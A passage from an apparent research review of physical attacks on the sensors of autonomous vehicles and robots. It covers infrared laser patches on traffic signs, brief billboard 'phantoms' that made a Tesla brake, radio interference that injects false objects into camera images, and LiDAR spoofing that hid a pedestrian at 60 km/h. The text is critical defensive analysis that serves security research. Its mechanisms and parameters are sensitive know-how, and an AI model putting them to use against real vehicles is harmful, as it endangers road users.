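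Both bright and dim surroundings can hinder the attack. Bright surroundings overwhelm the lamp, and Guo and colleagues suggest that an attacker would have to avoid signs in direct sunlight. In dim surroundings the lamp dominates, but a camera normally lengthens its exposure, which blurs the stripes. Sayles and colleagues expected their attack to suit dim or controlled indoor lighting, but they set the camera's short exposures themselves. A camera that sets its own exposure in a dim room could be harder to fool, although a bright attack lamp would shorten that exposure somewhat.

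The attack's success also depends on the sign. In a stationary test at 16 metres, the simpler version caused errors on a yield sign in 54.8% of frames when the attacker knew the classifier's internals, and in none when the attacker didn't. The researchers suggest that the sign's inverted triangle is too distinctive for stripes to disguise.

Guo and colleagues tested GhostStripe on a small classifier based on AlexNet, a design from 2012, so its success rates are weak evidence about current models. They did not test whether a car would act on the false sign, and they knew of no public driving software that acted on signs recognised during a drive. The journal version, *Invisible Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), adds a software defence called GhostBuster, which looks for the stripes and restores the sign's normal appearance.

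### Infrared light reflected from a sign

Image sensors respond to some infrared light, which people cannot see. Most commercial cameras filter it out because it would spoil the colours, but some vehicle cameras have no filter so that they work better at night. In *Invisible Reflections*, Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2024) note that manufacturers rarely disclose which cameras have filters. To their knowledge, the Tesla Model 3's cameras have none. They tested four cameras without effective filtering, two of them automotive, and had to remove the filter from at least one.

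The attack shines an infrared laser on part of a sign. The sign's slightly rough surface scatters the light, and the scattered waves interfere to form a grainy pattern of bright and dark spots called speckle. Infrared light leaks through the colour filters over the camera's pixels, so the camera records a purple, magenta or orange patch. Outdoors, this patch covered 7% to 17% of the sign. The researchers computed its size, position and brightness to make the software misread or miss the sign, but did not choose what the software would report instead.

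Indoors, the computed patch succeeded every time against all eight combinations of sign and model in the main test. A randomly placed patch succeeded in at most 20% of attempts on the stop sign. On the speed-limit sign, it succeeded in 10% to 100% of attempts, depending on the model, so careful placement made no difference for one model on that sign.

The team then drove a camera towards the signs from 12 metres away at 5, 8 and 13 kilometres per hour. With the main test camera, classifiers misread the stop sign in 80% to 100% of frames and the speed-limit sign in 99% to 100%. These classifiers receive a cropped picture of a sign that another program has found. Detectors that search the whole picture gave more varied results. The table shows how often the attack on the stop sign succeeded indoors with a patch computed for a camera 6 metres away.

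| Detector | 4 m | 5 m | 6 m | 7 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| YOLOv3 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| YOLOv5 | 10% | 90% | 100% | 100% |

Sato and colleagues suggest that YOLO's design may be part of the reason it resisted the attack better than Faster R-CNN. The difference could also come from training, because the two YOLO models in the table learned from general photographs and Faster R-CNN learned from traffic signs. A YOLOv5 model trained on traffic signs failed on the speed-limit sign at all four distances. These results are mixed and YOLOv5 dates from 2020, so they are a poor basis for predicting how detectors from 2025 or 2026 would perform.

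The "daytime" driving tests took place in weak light, averaging 982 lux, about one-thirtieth of the level Köhler and colleagues give for a clear midday. The researchers still had to move the laser closer to the sign than at night. They expect the attack to fail in strong sunshine unless the attacker uses a laser from the most hazardous class. Indoors, a patch computed for 100 lux worked on the stop sign up to about 230 lux but mostly failed above that. On the speed-limit sign, it worked at every level they tried, up to 300 lux, probably because the patch stands out more on white than on red.

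In a separate test, the attack worked with the laser up to 25 metres from the sign. Beyond that, the beam spread too much to form the pattern, and the success rate fell to zero. Moving the camera sideways generally weakened the attack more than moving it closer or further away, because the speckle looks different from another angle.

An infrared filter blocks the attack but sacrifices some night vision. Sato and colleagues also tried PatchCleanser, a defence that covers parts of a picture and checks whether the classifier's answers agree. It certified wrong answers in a third of cases, with and without an attack, because covering part of a sign can hide the digits or letters that identify it. A simple detector that looks for the colour and grain of speckle did better, catching 96% of attacked pictures by day with 2.7% false alarms, and 92% at night with 6.7%. The paper's introduction pairs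 the 96% daytime detection rate with the 6.7% night-time false alarm rate. Each test used only 75 attacked and 75 normal pictures from one camera, so the detector still needs testing on other cameras and signs.

### Images that last a fraction of a second

Anyone looking at a projected pedestrian or a false road sign on a digital billboard can see it. A driver can still miss it if it disappears quickly, and may not know afterwards why the car braked. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) called such flat images "phantoms" and tested them on two commercial driver-assistance systems. A false sign hidden in a billboard advertisement made a Tesla Model X stop in the middle of a road, and a pedestrian projected onto the road made it brake. The Mobileye 630, a device that warns the driver, gave false alerts. The Tesla tests covered two hardware generations, HW 2.5 and HW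 3.

The paper's summary describes phantoms that last "a few milliseconds", but the reported times needed to fool the systems are much longer. Vumetric's *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* (2020) gives 0.42 seconds to fool the Tesla reliably and an eighth of a second for the Mobileye device. Kaspersky's *Tesla and Mobileye autopilots duped by “phantoms”* gives similar figures of 400 and 125 milliseconds. The fastest flicker people can see has a cycle of 11 to 20 milliseconds, far shorter than either phantom. The attack therefore depends on the driver not paying attention, rather than on the phantom being too brief to see.

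Requiring an object to appear for longer would stop more phantoms, but it would also delay the response to real pedestrians. At 60 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 2 metres in an eighth of a second and 7 metres in 0.42 seconds.

An attacker doesn't have to be near the road. An earlier paper by the same group, also called *Phantom of the ADAS*, describes projecting images from a drone or displaying them on a hacked billboard. But Sato and colleagues note that earlier projection attacks worked only under particular lighting conditions, such as at night. Kaspersky adds that a projection on an unsuitable surface can look very different from a real object, partly because of perspective. A figure projected onto the road can have the right proportions from one position, but its shape changes as the car approaches. A billboard avoids both problems because it produces its own light and has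 a flat surface made for pictures.

The researchers also built a phantom detector that examines an object's surroundings, surface and reflected light. Security Affairs reports an AUC of 0.99, meaning the detector ranks the phantom as more suspicious in 99% of random pairs of a phantom and a real object. That score alone doesn't show how often the detector would raise false alarms on a road where nearly every sign and pedestrian is real.

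## How can radio waves change a camera's picture?

An electromagnetic interference attack uses radio waves to induce false voltages in the circuits that carry a camera's picture after the pixels have collected their light, or in the cables attached to those circuits. Unlike light, which has to enter the lens directly or by reflection from something in view, radio waves can reach the camera from behind, through a plastic housing or gaps in a metal one.

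A radio wave consists of electric and magnetic fields that reverse direction many times a second. These fields push the electrons in nearby metal back and forth, which produces a voltage. Engineers shape antennas to do this well, but cables and the copper traces on circuit boards do it too. A cable or trace responds most strongly near certain frequencies, which depend on its length, its shape and the parts around it. How much of the transmitted signal it picks up also depends on distance, angle and the camera's casing, according to *Security of Cyber-physical Systems Under Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks* (Jiang, Long and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 80 studies.

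The effect of the extra voltage depends on whether the wire is analogue or digital. The voltage on an analogue wire represents an amount of light, so any change in it changes the brightness, whereas a digital wire's voltage represents only a 0 or a 1. If a receiver treats anything above 0.5 volts as a 1, adding 0.2 volts to a wire at zero changes nothing, but adding 0.6 volts flips the bit. Weak interference can therefore alter an analogue picture slightly and leave a digital one intact, while strong interference can make a digital camera lose a whole row of pixels.

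### Timing and position in a CCD

A CCD exposes all its pixels at once but measures them one at a time. In the common "interline" layout, each pixel passes its charge to a column of storage cells beside it when the exposure ends. The columns then shift their charges down row by row into a horizontal register, which sends them one by one to a single amplifier and digitiser. *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors*, by Köhler, Baker and Martinovic, argues that this design makes CCDs unusually vulnerable. The charge travels a long way before it is amplified, the amplifier strengthens the interference along with the picture, and a brief signal can affect a single pixel because the pixels are read one at a time.

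Because the sensor measures pixels one after another, the timing of interference also determines where it appears in the picture. A sensor with *C* columns and *R* rows that takes *F* pictures a second measures *C* × *R* × *F* pixels a second. With 1,000 columns, 800 rows and 25 pictures a second, that is 20 million pixels a second, or one every 50 nanoseconds. If interference begins 10 milliseconds into the readout, the sensor has already measured 200,000 pixels, or 200 full rows. Interference lasting 5 microseconds would then change the first 100 pixels of the next row, while interference lasting a millisecond would change the next 20 rows.

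Köhler, Baker and Martinovic tested an industrial CCD camera and a simpler surveillance camera in a dark, shielded box. An antenna about 3 centimetres away transmitted a tenth of a watt, and the interference disturbed both cameras' pictures. In the industrial camera's nearly black picture, they produced a faint copy of their group's logo, and Google's image-recognition service read its words correctly. They assumed that an attacker cannot see the camera's output and so cannot tell when a readout begins. As a result, the logo appeared at an unpredictable position, sometimes split between two frames, and its colours were wrong.

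The team also ran one test with the lights on. The industrial camera filmed a box with two barcodes, using settings suited to a warehouse with ceiling lamps, while the antenna sent random noise. The noise was barely visible in the pictures. Without the noise, software found the barcodes in more than 99% of frames as long as the camera gathered or amplified enough light. With it, the rate fell to 1% at the most vulnerable setting. Longer exposures weakened the attack because they increased the contrast between the bars and the background.

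### Patterns in normal light

Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *GhostShot*, produced clear grey and coloured patterns in CCD pictures under normal lighting. Their method relies on aliasing, since the digitiser samples the voltage only once per pixel. If the interference completes a whole number of cycles between one pixel and the next, every pixel changes by the same amount:

change = *A* · sin φ.

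Here *A* is the wave's amplitude, or strength, and φ is its phase, the point in its cycle when sampling happens. Each pixel gains *A* if sampled at the crest and loses *A* if sampled at the trough. Radio interference can thus darken part of a picture directly, which a lamp cannot do. In one of Ren and colleagues' pictures, injected letters had an average brightness of 120 on a background of 181. Köhler, Baker and Martinovic had assumed that interference could only brighten a pixel.

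If the frequency is slightly off, each sample lands at a slightly different point in the cycle, and the picture shows light and dark stripes. A false wave of 250 cycles a second puts ten horizontal bands into each picture from a camera that takes 25 pictures a second. A faster false wave that fits one or more cycles into each row makes vertical or slanting stripes. An attacker can draw a shape by varying the signal's strength and phase as the readout moves across the picture.

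Attackers can control colour because each pixel sits under a colour filter. One row alternates between red and green filters, and the next between green and blue. At some frequencies, the digitiser samples the wave at opposite points in its cycle on successive pixels. If every pixel on a grey surface reads 100 and *A* is 40, the red pixels in a red-green row rise to 140 and the green ones fall to 60, so the row looks reddish. Reversing the phase swaps the two values and makes it look greenish. By treating the two kinds of row separately, Ren and colleagues could produce any hue, but they could not control how vivid it was. They also needed different frequencies for grey and coloured patterns, so a single signal could not draw both.

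The researchers tested 15 commercial CCD cameras in their original metal cases. They produced coloured patterns on all of them and reported grey patterns on ten. The nine surveillance cameras with analogue output were easier to influence than the six digital ones. Interference could raise brightness by 114 to 156 levels out of 255 on the analogue models, compared with 41 to 103 on the digital ones. Surrounding light limited the effect only where the image was already too black to darken or too white to brighten.

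Ren and colleagues assumed an attacker who can practise on a camera of the same model. To place a pattern at a chosen position, the attacker also has to know when each readout starts. The researchers showed that an attacker can work this out from the camera's faint radio emissions. They adjusted the injected colours after looking at trial results, which an attacker who cannot see the target camera's picture could do only on the practice camera.

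### Lost rows in a CMOS camera

Robots rarely carry CCDs today, since CMOS sensors have replaced them in most consumer products and vehicles. A CMOS sensor has an amplifier in every pixel, so interference has less chance to enter the signal before it is amplified. Köhler, Baker and Martinovic saw no effect on two CMOS cameras, and Ren and colleagues reported that their effect did not appear on CMOS models either. But a CMOS camera still sends its picture to a processor, and interference can also enter through that link.

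The idea of attacking the transmission line between a camera's sensor and processor came from accidental faults. Owners of phones, webcams and small computers had posted pictures crossed by purple stripes, and some suspected stray interference. In *GlitchHiker*, Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2023) reproduced the stripes and traced them to the transmission line. When they moved a transmitting probe along a camera and shielded the other parts, stripes appeared only when the probe was over that line.

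Such links normally use pairs of wires to resist interference. The receiver measures only the voltage difference between the two wires, so interference that adds 5 units to both leaves the difference unchanged. Strong interference nearby may add 5 units to one wire and 3 to the other, and this 2-unit change in the difference can corrupt a bit. On the small Raspberry Pi computer that Jiang and colleagues examined, the picture then loses the damaged row, as in the cameras that Zhang et al. studied.

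In a colour picture, a missing row gives every row below it the wrong colours, because the image processor still treats the rows as alternating between red-green and green-blue from the top. It processes each red-green row below the gap as green-blue and vice versa, so it reads green values as red or blue, and red and blue values as green. A missing row would hardly matter in a black-and-white picture.

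For a leaf with red, green and blue values of 60, 150 and 40, the processor takes 150 as both red and blue. For green it gets a mixture of 60 and 40, or about 50. The leaf becomes 150, 50, 150, which is purple. A red object turns greenish, while a grey one keeps its colour because its three values are equal. If the link loses a second row further down, the order returns to normal, so the false colours appear only in a strip between the two missing rows. Losing two adjacent rows doesn't affect the colours, because the second loss immediately cancels the first.

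Jiang and colleagues could time two short bursts of interference to choose where a strip began and ended. They could do the same across successive video frames, again by monitoring the camera's emissions.

Missing rows also leave the picture too short. The processor in the test camera did not clear its memory between frames, so if 30 rows were lost, the bottom 30 rows of the picture still showed an earlier frame. Interference can also destroy the marker that ends a frame. The processor then keeps filling the same picture with rows from the next frame until another marker arrives. In both cases, the picture combines parts of frames taken at different moments, and an object that crosses the seam between them can appear cut or displaced.

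The team produced both strips and joined frames on all eight CMOS cameras it tested. Five were sealed consumer products: two dashcams, a home security camera, a face-recognition door system and a smartphone.

### Rainbow artefacts

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) later reported in *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* that interference can also enter a CMOS sensor's signal while it is still analogue, causing a previously undocumented effect. The amplifier in each pixel does not completely prevent this, because the amplified signal still travels as a voltage to a digitiser.

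The difference affects whether error checks can detect the attack. A corrupted digital row fails an error check, and the Raspberry Pi in the *GlitchHiker* experiments recorded numerous error messages during the attack. When interference changes the voltage before digitisation, the sensor converts the false value and sends it correctly. An error check on the link detects only changes made during transmission, so the false value passes. Zhang and colleagues say this attack does not trigger conventional digital integrity checks.

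The image processor then processes the false values as if they were real. Its colour reconstruction can spread them to neighbouring pixels, and automatic white balance can shift colours across the rest of the picture, as it did with the laser beams in *Rolling Colors*.

### What the false pictures do to perception

Jiang and colleagues pointed cameras at a monitor showing 100 street scenes from BDD100K, a public collection of driving images. They used real interference to inject one coloured strip into each picture, at varying positions and widths, then ran four object detectors on the resulting pictures. The table gives averages over three cameras. One picture can count in several columns.

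| Detector | Any error | Object hidden | Object created | Object's class changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 82.7% | 69.4% | 41.4% | 16.5% |
| YOLOv4 | 85.7% | 69.4% | 50.9% | 23.4% |
| YOLOv5 | 93.4% | 78.5% | 67.4% | 28.9% |
| Faster R-CNN | 98.5% | 91.5% | 80.4% | 42.4% |

These numbers make the attacks look more harmful than they are, because an attack counted as successful if it hid, created or changed at least one object anywhere in the picture. On a street with twenty parked cars, hiding any one of them would count, even one at the far end whose loss may have no effect on driving. The 91.5% for Faster R-CNN is the share of pictures with at least one missing object, and the share of objects that went missing could be much lower.

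The ranking of the detectors also doesn't show how robust they are in general. Faster R-CNN did worst here, but it lost fewer objects than SSD when *They See Me Rollin'* tested both with laser stripes. The newest detector in the table dates from 2020, and a current model might handle purple strips better, particularly if it was trained on them.

In a second test with faces, a strip hid at least one person in 64.7% of pictures for one face detector and 62.1% for another. It created a false face in about 15% of pictures.

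*GhostShot* poses a different problem because its injected patterns can look like real objects. Ren and colleagues injected false cars and people into 60 dim night scenes shown on a monitor. YOLOv4, YOLOv7 and Mask R-CNN detected the false cars in 97% to 100% of cases and the false people in all of them. The detectors worked as intended, since the pictures contained shapes that looked like cars and people. A more accurate detector would probably report them just as reliably, so the age of these models matters less than in the *GlitchHiker* tests.

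The same team attacked two fire detectors, using 100 pictures with fire and 100 without from each of two collections. They injected flames into the pictures without fire and covered the flames in the others with stripes. Accuracy fell from 77–83% to 15–21%. Random guessing would have scored about 50%, so the interference was steering the detectors toward wrong answers rather than just adding noise. The accuracy of a classifier for cancer cells fell from 66% to 40%, though 66% was already poor.

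People did not reliably notice the changes. Forty volunteers viewed a mixture of real and falsified pictures. The injected patterns were designed to suit the pictures' backgrounds. The volunteers missed 54% of the falsified pictures and suspected 30% of the real ones. They knew that some pictures were false, so a remote operator who glances at a robot's video might do worse.

All of these rates come from cameras under real interference. *GlitchHiker* used simulation only for attacks on a chosen object. The researchers imitated the lost rows in software, searched for strips that would hide a truck or turn a traffic light into a stop sign, and then reproduced examples on a real camera. The colours sometimes differed from the simulation because the camera kept adjusting its exposure, which could change the detector's output. Success rates from simulations such as the 2024 framework by Zhang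 et al. therefore need checking against a live camera, as with the recorded laser stripes.

### How close the attacker has to be

| Study | Entry point | Cameras affected | Longest distance with an effect | What the attacker needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Köhler, Baker and Martinovic | Analogue signal | 2 of 2 CCD, 0 of 2 CMOS | Up to about 50 cm | Response of the same camera model |
| *GhostShot* | Analogue signal | 15 of 15 CCD | 1 m | Same, plus readout timing to place a pattern |
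| *GlitchHiker* | Digital link | 8 of 8 CMOS | Just over 30 cm | Camera model and frame rate, plus frame timing to place a strip |

Most tests used much shorter distances than these maximums. Ren and colleagues ran their perception tests with the antenna 7 centimetres from one analogue surveillance camera, and reached a metre only with a directional antenna. In *GlitchHiker*, the standard equipment worked 1.5 to 8 centimetres from the cameras. Both teams amplified their signals well beyond the tenth of a watt that Köhler, Baker and Martinovic used.

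Papers often suggest that a stronger transmitter would extend the range. In open space, received power falls with the square of distance, so the power needed for the same effect grows as

*P* ∝ *d*².

If the power needed grows with the square of the distance, going from 7 centimetres to 1 metre would take about 200 times the power, and going to 10 metres about 20,000 times. Ren and colleagues' measurements fitted this rule within a margin of error, but they worked at distances shorter than one wavelength, where fields behave less regularly than they do far from an antenna. The rule is therefore unreliable for predicting an attack from across a room. A signal strong enough for such an attack would also disturb other electronics nearby. Jiang, Long and colleagues conclude that claims of longer range remain largely unverified.

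Movement also makes these attacks harder. In tests by Köhler, Baker and Martinovic, the antenna had more effect from 20 centimetres than from 10, because it stood at a different angle to the camera. Both distance and angle change continuously when a robot turns or drives past. According to Jiang, Long and colleagues, sensitivity to these changes often restricts precise attacks to stationary targets. They add that in almost all attacks that set a sensor's output to a particular value, the researchers could watch that output while they adjusted the signal.

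An attacker can get around the robot's movement by fixing the transmitter to it. Jiang, Ji and colleagues built a battery-powered transmitter less than 15 centimetres long and attached it to the back of a car's dashcam. In their published pictures from the test, cars disappeared, a false person and a false train appeared, and the detector mistook one car for a truck and another for a boat. The paper gives no success rate for this test, but it shows that an attacker needs only a short time alone with the machine, for example during cleaning or repair, and can then start the interference remotely.

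## How can distance sensors be made to invent or miss obstacles?

The attacks described so far corrupt a camera's picture, from which software has to infer how far away things are. A LiDAR measures distance directly, by timing the reflection of a short infrared pulse. Since the light travels out and back, the distance is

*d* = *c* · Δ*t* / 2,

where *c* is the speed of light and Δ*t* is the delay. Light covers about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond (a billionth of a second), so a delay of 100 nanoseconds means a round trip of 30 metres and an object 15 metres away. A timing error of one nanosecond moves the point by 15 centimetres.

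If an attacker's pulse enters a LiDAR's receiver while the sensor is waiting for a reflection, the LiDAR can report a false point. The point appears in the direction the laser was aimed when it fired, at a distance that depends only on when the attacker's pulse arrived. The attacker's pulse usually has to be stronger than the true reflection to replace it.

In the simplest spoofing attack, the attacker records the LiDAR's pulse and sends it back. If the attacker stands 30 metres away, the pulse takes 100 nanoseconds to arrive and the reply takes another 100, so the false point can't be closer than 30 metres. To create a point 15 metres from the car, the attacker has to send a pulse at the moment the LiDAR fires, before there is anything to record, and so has to predict the LiDAR's next pulse. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues explain in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous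 Driving Vehicle* (2025) that this requires knowing the LiDAR's scan pattern and where it is pointing at each moment.

An attacker with that knowledge can also remove an object by moving its points far away, or so close to the sensor that the LiDAR discards them. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes a cruder method that needs no prediction, in which the attacker fires a laser so rapidly that nearly every measurement contains several false returns and the point cloud becomes random.

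Returns at random times hide an object by scattering its points. A LiDAR with a range of 150 metres has to wait 1,000 nanoseconds for each reflection, so a return at a random time in that interval puts the point anywhere along those 150 metres. Suppose a pedestrian would normally produce 100 points within one metre of depth. If all 100 land at random distances, on average fewer than one falls within that metre, so the points remain in the scan but no longer form the shape of a person.

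### From a few points to thousands

The survey *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) traces LiDAR spoofing to a 2015 replay attack in which Petit and colleagues, working from a distance of one metre, made real objects seem closer or further away. In 2019, a method called Adv-LiDAR also accounted for the detection software. It calculated which false points Baidu's Apollo platform would detect as an obstacle, and used them to create a false obstacle 2 to 8 metres in front of the vehicle.

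In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020), the researchers could reliably inject at most 200 points into a Velodyne VLP-16, an early LiDAR that many of these studies used. By 2023, an attack called PLA-LiDAR could inject up to 4,200. According to the survey *Navigating Threats* (2024), the attacker could choose the shape and position of these points to imitate a particular object. A 2024 study by researchers at the University of California, Irvine, and Keio University in Japan reached about 7,000, replacing 99% of the points in an 83-degree sector.

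### What newer LiDARs changed

The same 2024 study tested newer LiDARs with two features that make spoofing harder. One is timing randomisation, which varies the interval between pulses so that an attacker can't predict when the next one will come. If each pulse leaves up to 200 nanoseconds earlier or later than expected, a false point can land up to 30 metres from its intended place. A few thousand such points scatter as noise instead of forming the shape of a car.

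The other feature is pulse fingerprinting. Two of the LiDAR models that Sato and colleagues measured send a pair of pulses for each measurement and vary the gap between them. The receiver is thought to accept only reflections with the right gap, although manufacturers do not publish the details. Manufacturers added the feature to keep LiDARs on nearby vehicles from interfering with each other, and the protection against attackers was a side effect.

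Newswise's *Autonomous vehicle technology vulnerable to road object spoofing and vanishing attacks* quotes Sato as saying that injecting a chosen pattern works only on first-generation LiDARs. Hiding real objects with rapid, unsynchronised pulses, however, doesn't require predicting the LiDAR's timing, so timing randomisation doesn't prevent it. The team hid five real cars this way. Fingerprinting limited this attack because most of the false pulses had the wrong gap.

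But a two-pulse code is easy to match by accident. The more pulses an attacker sends, the more likely some pair has the right gap. A laser that fires too fast overheats and loses power, which limits how quickly an attacker can send pulses. In the 2025 study, Sato and colleagues got around this by firing only while the LiDAR was scanning the target, so the laser could cool for the rest of each scan. They call this adaptive high-frequency removal.

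They tested it indoors on two Hesai LiDARs, the AT128 and the XT32, with the laser 2 metres from the sensor. The older method removed at most about 20% of the points in the target sector, while the adaptive one removed all of them on the AT128 and 96% on the XT32. Over wider sectors, where the attacking laser had less time to cool, the XT32 kept more of its points than the AT128. In a sector 60 degrees wide, the attack removed 38% of the XT32's points and 90% of the AT128's. The older method already worked against a third model, the Livox Mid-360, because its code was so simple.

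A longer code would be harder to match, but Sato and colleagues point out that doubling the number of pulses would double the laser energy, which may exceed what is safe for eyes. Using more of the permitted energy for authentication would also shorten the LiDAR's range. Fingerprinting is therefore a partial defence against removal, though these results include no case of an attacker drawing a chosen object in the point cloud of a fingerprinted LiDAR.

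### Road tests at up to 60 kilometres per hour

Before 2025, researchers had tested LiDAR spoofing only over short distances, at most 15 metres in the work that Sato and colleagues list, and only on vehicles that were stationary or moving at walking pace. Sato and colleagues ran their own tests on a straight, flat private road. A car with a LiDAR on its roof drove towards a pedestrian standing 2 metres to the side of the lane, while an automatic tracking system kept a roadside laser aimed at the LiDAR from up to 110 metres away. They made four runs at each of six speeds, from 10 to 60 kilometres per hour.

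The researchers used the older removal method on one LiDAR, a Livox Horizon, which is a newer model but not one of the three in which they identified fingerprinting. They used the adaptive method on the other, the AT128, which has fingerprinting. The table shows how often the detection software missed the pedestrian with the car at 60 kilometres per hour. For the rates without an attack, the paper gives a single set for all speeds, as shares of pedestrians detected, which the table converts to shares missed.

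| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, no attack | Horizon, attack | AT128, no attack | AT128, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |

The Horizon result is strong evidence of danger. At 60 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 5 metres in the 0.3 seconds it might take to detect an obstacle and start braking, then needs about 20 metres more to stop. It could not stop in time for a pedestrian who first appears 20 metres away.

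The AT128 result is weaker than the paper's summary of 100% success up to 40 metres suggests. The attack clearly hid the pedestrian at longer distances. Between 20 and 30 metres, the range that determines whether the car can stop, it made no measurable difference, and the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without it. Sato and colleagues attribute the drop in success at close range to their equipment, which fires only when it detects the LiDAR's own light and sometimes failed to detect it. They expect better equipment to fix this. The detector's poor performance without an attack also makes the remaining effect hard to measure.

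Higher speed did not make either attack less successful, whereas the laser-triggered patches in *L-HAWK* lost much of their effect between 10 and 50 kilometres per hour. This suggests that automatic tracking can largely solve the aiming problem on a straight road. The tests did not cover bends or hills.

The team also injected a false wall into a Velodyne VLP-32c, which has a predictable scan pattern. With the car travelling at 60 kilometres per hour, the wall contained about 1,000 points on average at a distance of 20 to 30 metres, and about 250 at 50 to 60 metres. Even a brief injection can be dangerous, since a few frames can be enough to trigger hard braking.

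To see how a vehicle would react, the researchers attacked a small self-driving platform running Autoware.ai, an open-source driving system. Without an attack, the platform stopped 7 metres from an inflatable model of an SUV. When the attack removed the model's points, the platform drove into the model at about 5 kilometres per hour. In another test, at 15 kilometres per hour, it stopped in front of a false wall and stayed there until the attack ended. The researchers kept speeds low for safety, and the vehicles used the older VLP-32c. Their software detected obstacles by grouping nearby points, a simpler method than a modern neural network. No test used a self-driving vehicle at high speed.

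*From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to detecting attacks, using the raw signal that a LiDAR normally discards. The 2026 work on neural reconstruction uses the same signal to try to recover the hidden scene.

### Which detectors fail

Nearly all of these studies used detectors from around 2018 to 2020. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) tested nine more recent ones by adding simulated attacks to 195 recordings of real drives from the Waymo Open Dataset. Each recording lasted about 20 seconds and alternated between 3.2 seconds of normal data and 3.2 seconds of attack.

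To inject a false car, they copied the points of real cars from other recordings into the scene, 15 to 20 metres ahead, and deleted any points the false car would have blocked. The injection succeeded if the detector drew a box that closely matched the false car. To hide a real vehicle, they deleted points around it at the rates that Sato and colleagues had measured on the AT128. The removal succeeded if no box closely matched the vehicle.

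The table gives each detector's accuracy on normal data and the attacks' success rates. The injection column is for attacks that add 500 to 1,000 points forming a stationary car on the road. The removal column is for attacks that remove 90% of the points in a 60-degree sector.

| Detector | Scans used | Normal accuracy score | Injection succeeds | Removal succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 32% | 77% |
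| LoGoNet (with cameras) | 1 | 68.6 | 37% | 68% |
| PHiM | 1 | 68.7 | 33% | 74% |
| CenterFormer | 1 | 69.9 | 34% | 73% |
| DSVT | 1 | 74.0 | 37% | 71% |
| CenterPoint, 4 scans | 4 | 69.1 | 45% | 59% |
| MSF, 4 scans | 4 | 74.7 | 46% | 53% |
| MSF, 8 scans | 8 | 74.4 | 54% | 54% |
| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 50% | 50% |

Temporal models, which combine several successive scans, lost fewer real vehicles but accepted more false ones. The cleanest comparison is between the benchmark's two versions of CenterPoint. Using four scans instead of one cut the success rate of removal attacks from 77% to 59% and raised that of injection attacks from 32% to 45%. Combining scans did not help when the simulation deleted every point in a sector 20 degrees wide. Removal then succeeded at least 94% of the time against all nine detectors.

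Zhang and colleagues describe this pattern as a trade-off, with detectors that do better on normal data being harder to fool by removal but easier to fool by injection. The number of scans a detector uses seems to explain more of the pattern than its accuracy does. DSVT is nearly as accurate as the best temporal models, but injection succeeded against it only 37% of the time. LoGoNet, which also uses camera images, resisted injection no better than DSVT, even though the images contained no false car.

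The paper also suggests that training may explain the injection results. Developers often paste cars from one scan into another to give the detector more training examples. An injected car looks much like a pasted one, so the detector may learn to accept it. Zhang and colleagues tested this indirectly by adding a memory to PHiM that compares each new scan with the model's prediction before detection. Removal became slightly less successful and injection generally more successful, which they take as support for the training explanation. Training the same detector with and without pasted cars would be a more direct test.

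Temporal models, which combine several scans, depend heavily on the newest one. When a removal attack in a 40-degree sector affected only the current scan, the four-scan CenterPoint missed about 47% of the targets, up from none. After four attacked scans, it missed about 90%. One clean scan then reduced the rate to about 15%, although the other three scans in its memory were still corrupted. The model can therefore recover quickly once an attack stops, but a single bad scan can also outweigh several good ones.

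A standard accuracy score would barely reveal the problem. Under the injection attack in the table, CenterPoint detected about a third of the false cars, but its score fell only from 65.7 to 65.2. The score averages over all the real objects in the data, so one false car ahead barely changes it. Confidence thresholds would not filter out all the false cars, because most detectors gave at least a fifth of them a confidence above 0.7.

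The removal figures probably overstate the danger somewhat, because the benchmark counts an imprecisely placed box as a miss, though a real car might still brake for it. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that the ranking of the detectors needs checking against real lasers.

### Moving a robot's estimate of its own position

Many robots also use LiDAR to work out where they are. Scan matching compares each new point cloud with an earlier one, or with a map, and looks for the movement that best aligns the two. SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping) uses this to build a map while locating the robot in it.

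Scan matching still works well when some points are missing, so a randomly placed attack often does little. In *SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025) looked for places where scan matching is fragile. In a long corridor, for example, a robot can use the side walls to determine its position from left to right, but they look the same however far it has travelled. It can measure its progress only from the wall at the end.

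The matching software represents this with a matrix,

*H* = Σ *J*ᵢᵀ*J*ᵢ,

where *J*ᵢ describes how much the mismatch at point *i* changes when the estimated position changes. The smallest eigenvalue of *H* belongs to the direction in which the position is least certain. SLAMSpoof scores each point by how closely the direction it constrains most strongly lines up with this weak direction. The score runs from 0 to 1.

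Suppose the corridor scan has 200 points on the side walls and 10 on the end wall. Each point constrains the robot's position only in the direction perpendicular to its wall. Ignoring rotation, *H* has a value of 200 for sideways movement and 10 for forward movement. The end-wall points score 1 and the others score 0. Removing those 10 points, less than 5% of the scan, reduces the forward value to zero, so the software can no longer measure how far the robot has moved forward.

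SLAMSpoof then scores each place on a route by adding up the important points within the sector that one laser can reach and subtracting those outside it. Streets with buildings on all sides score low because the important points are spread out, while open areas with a few features in one direction score high.

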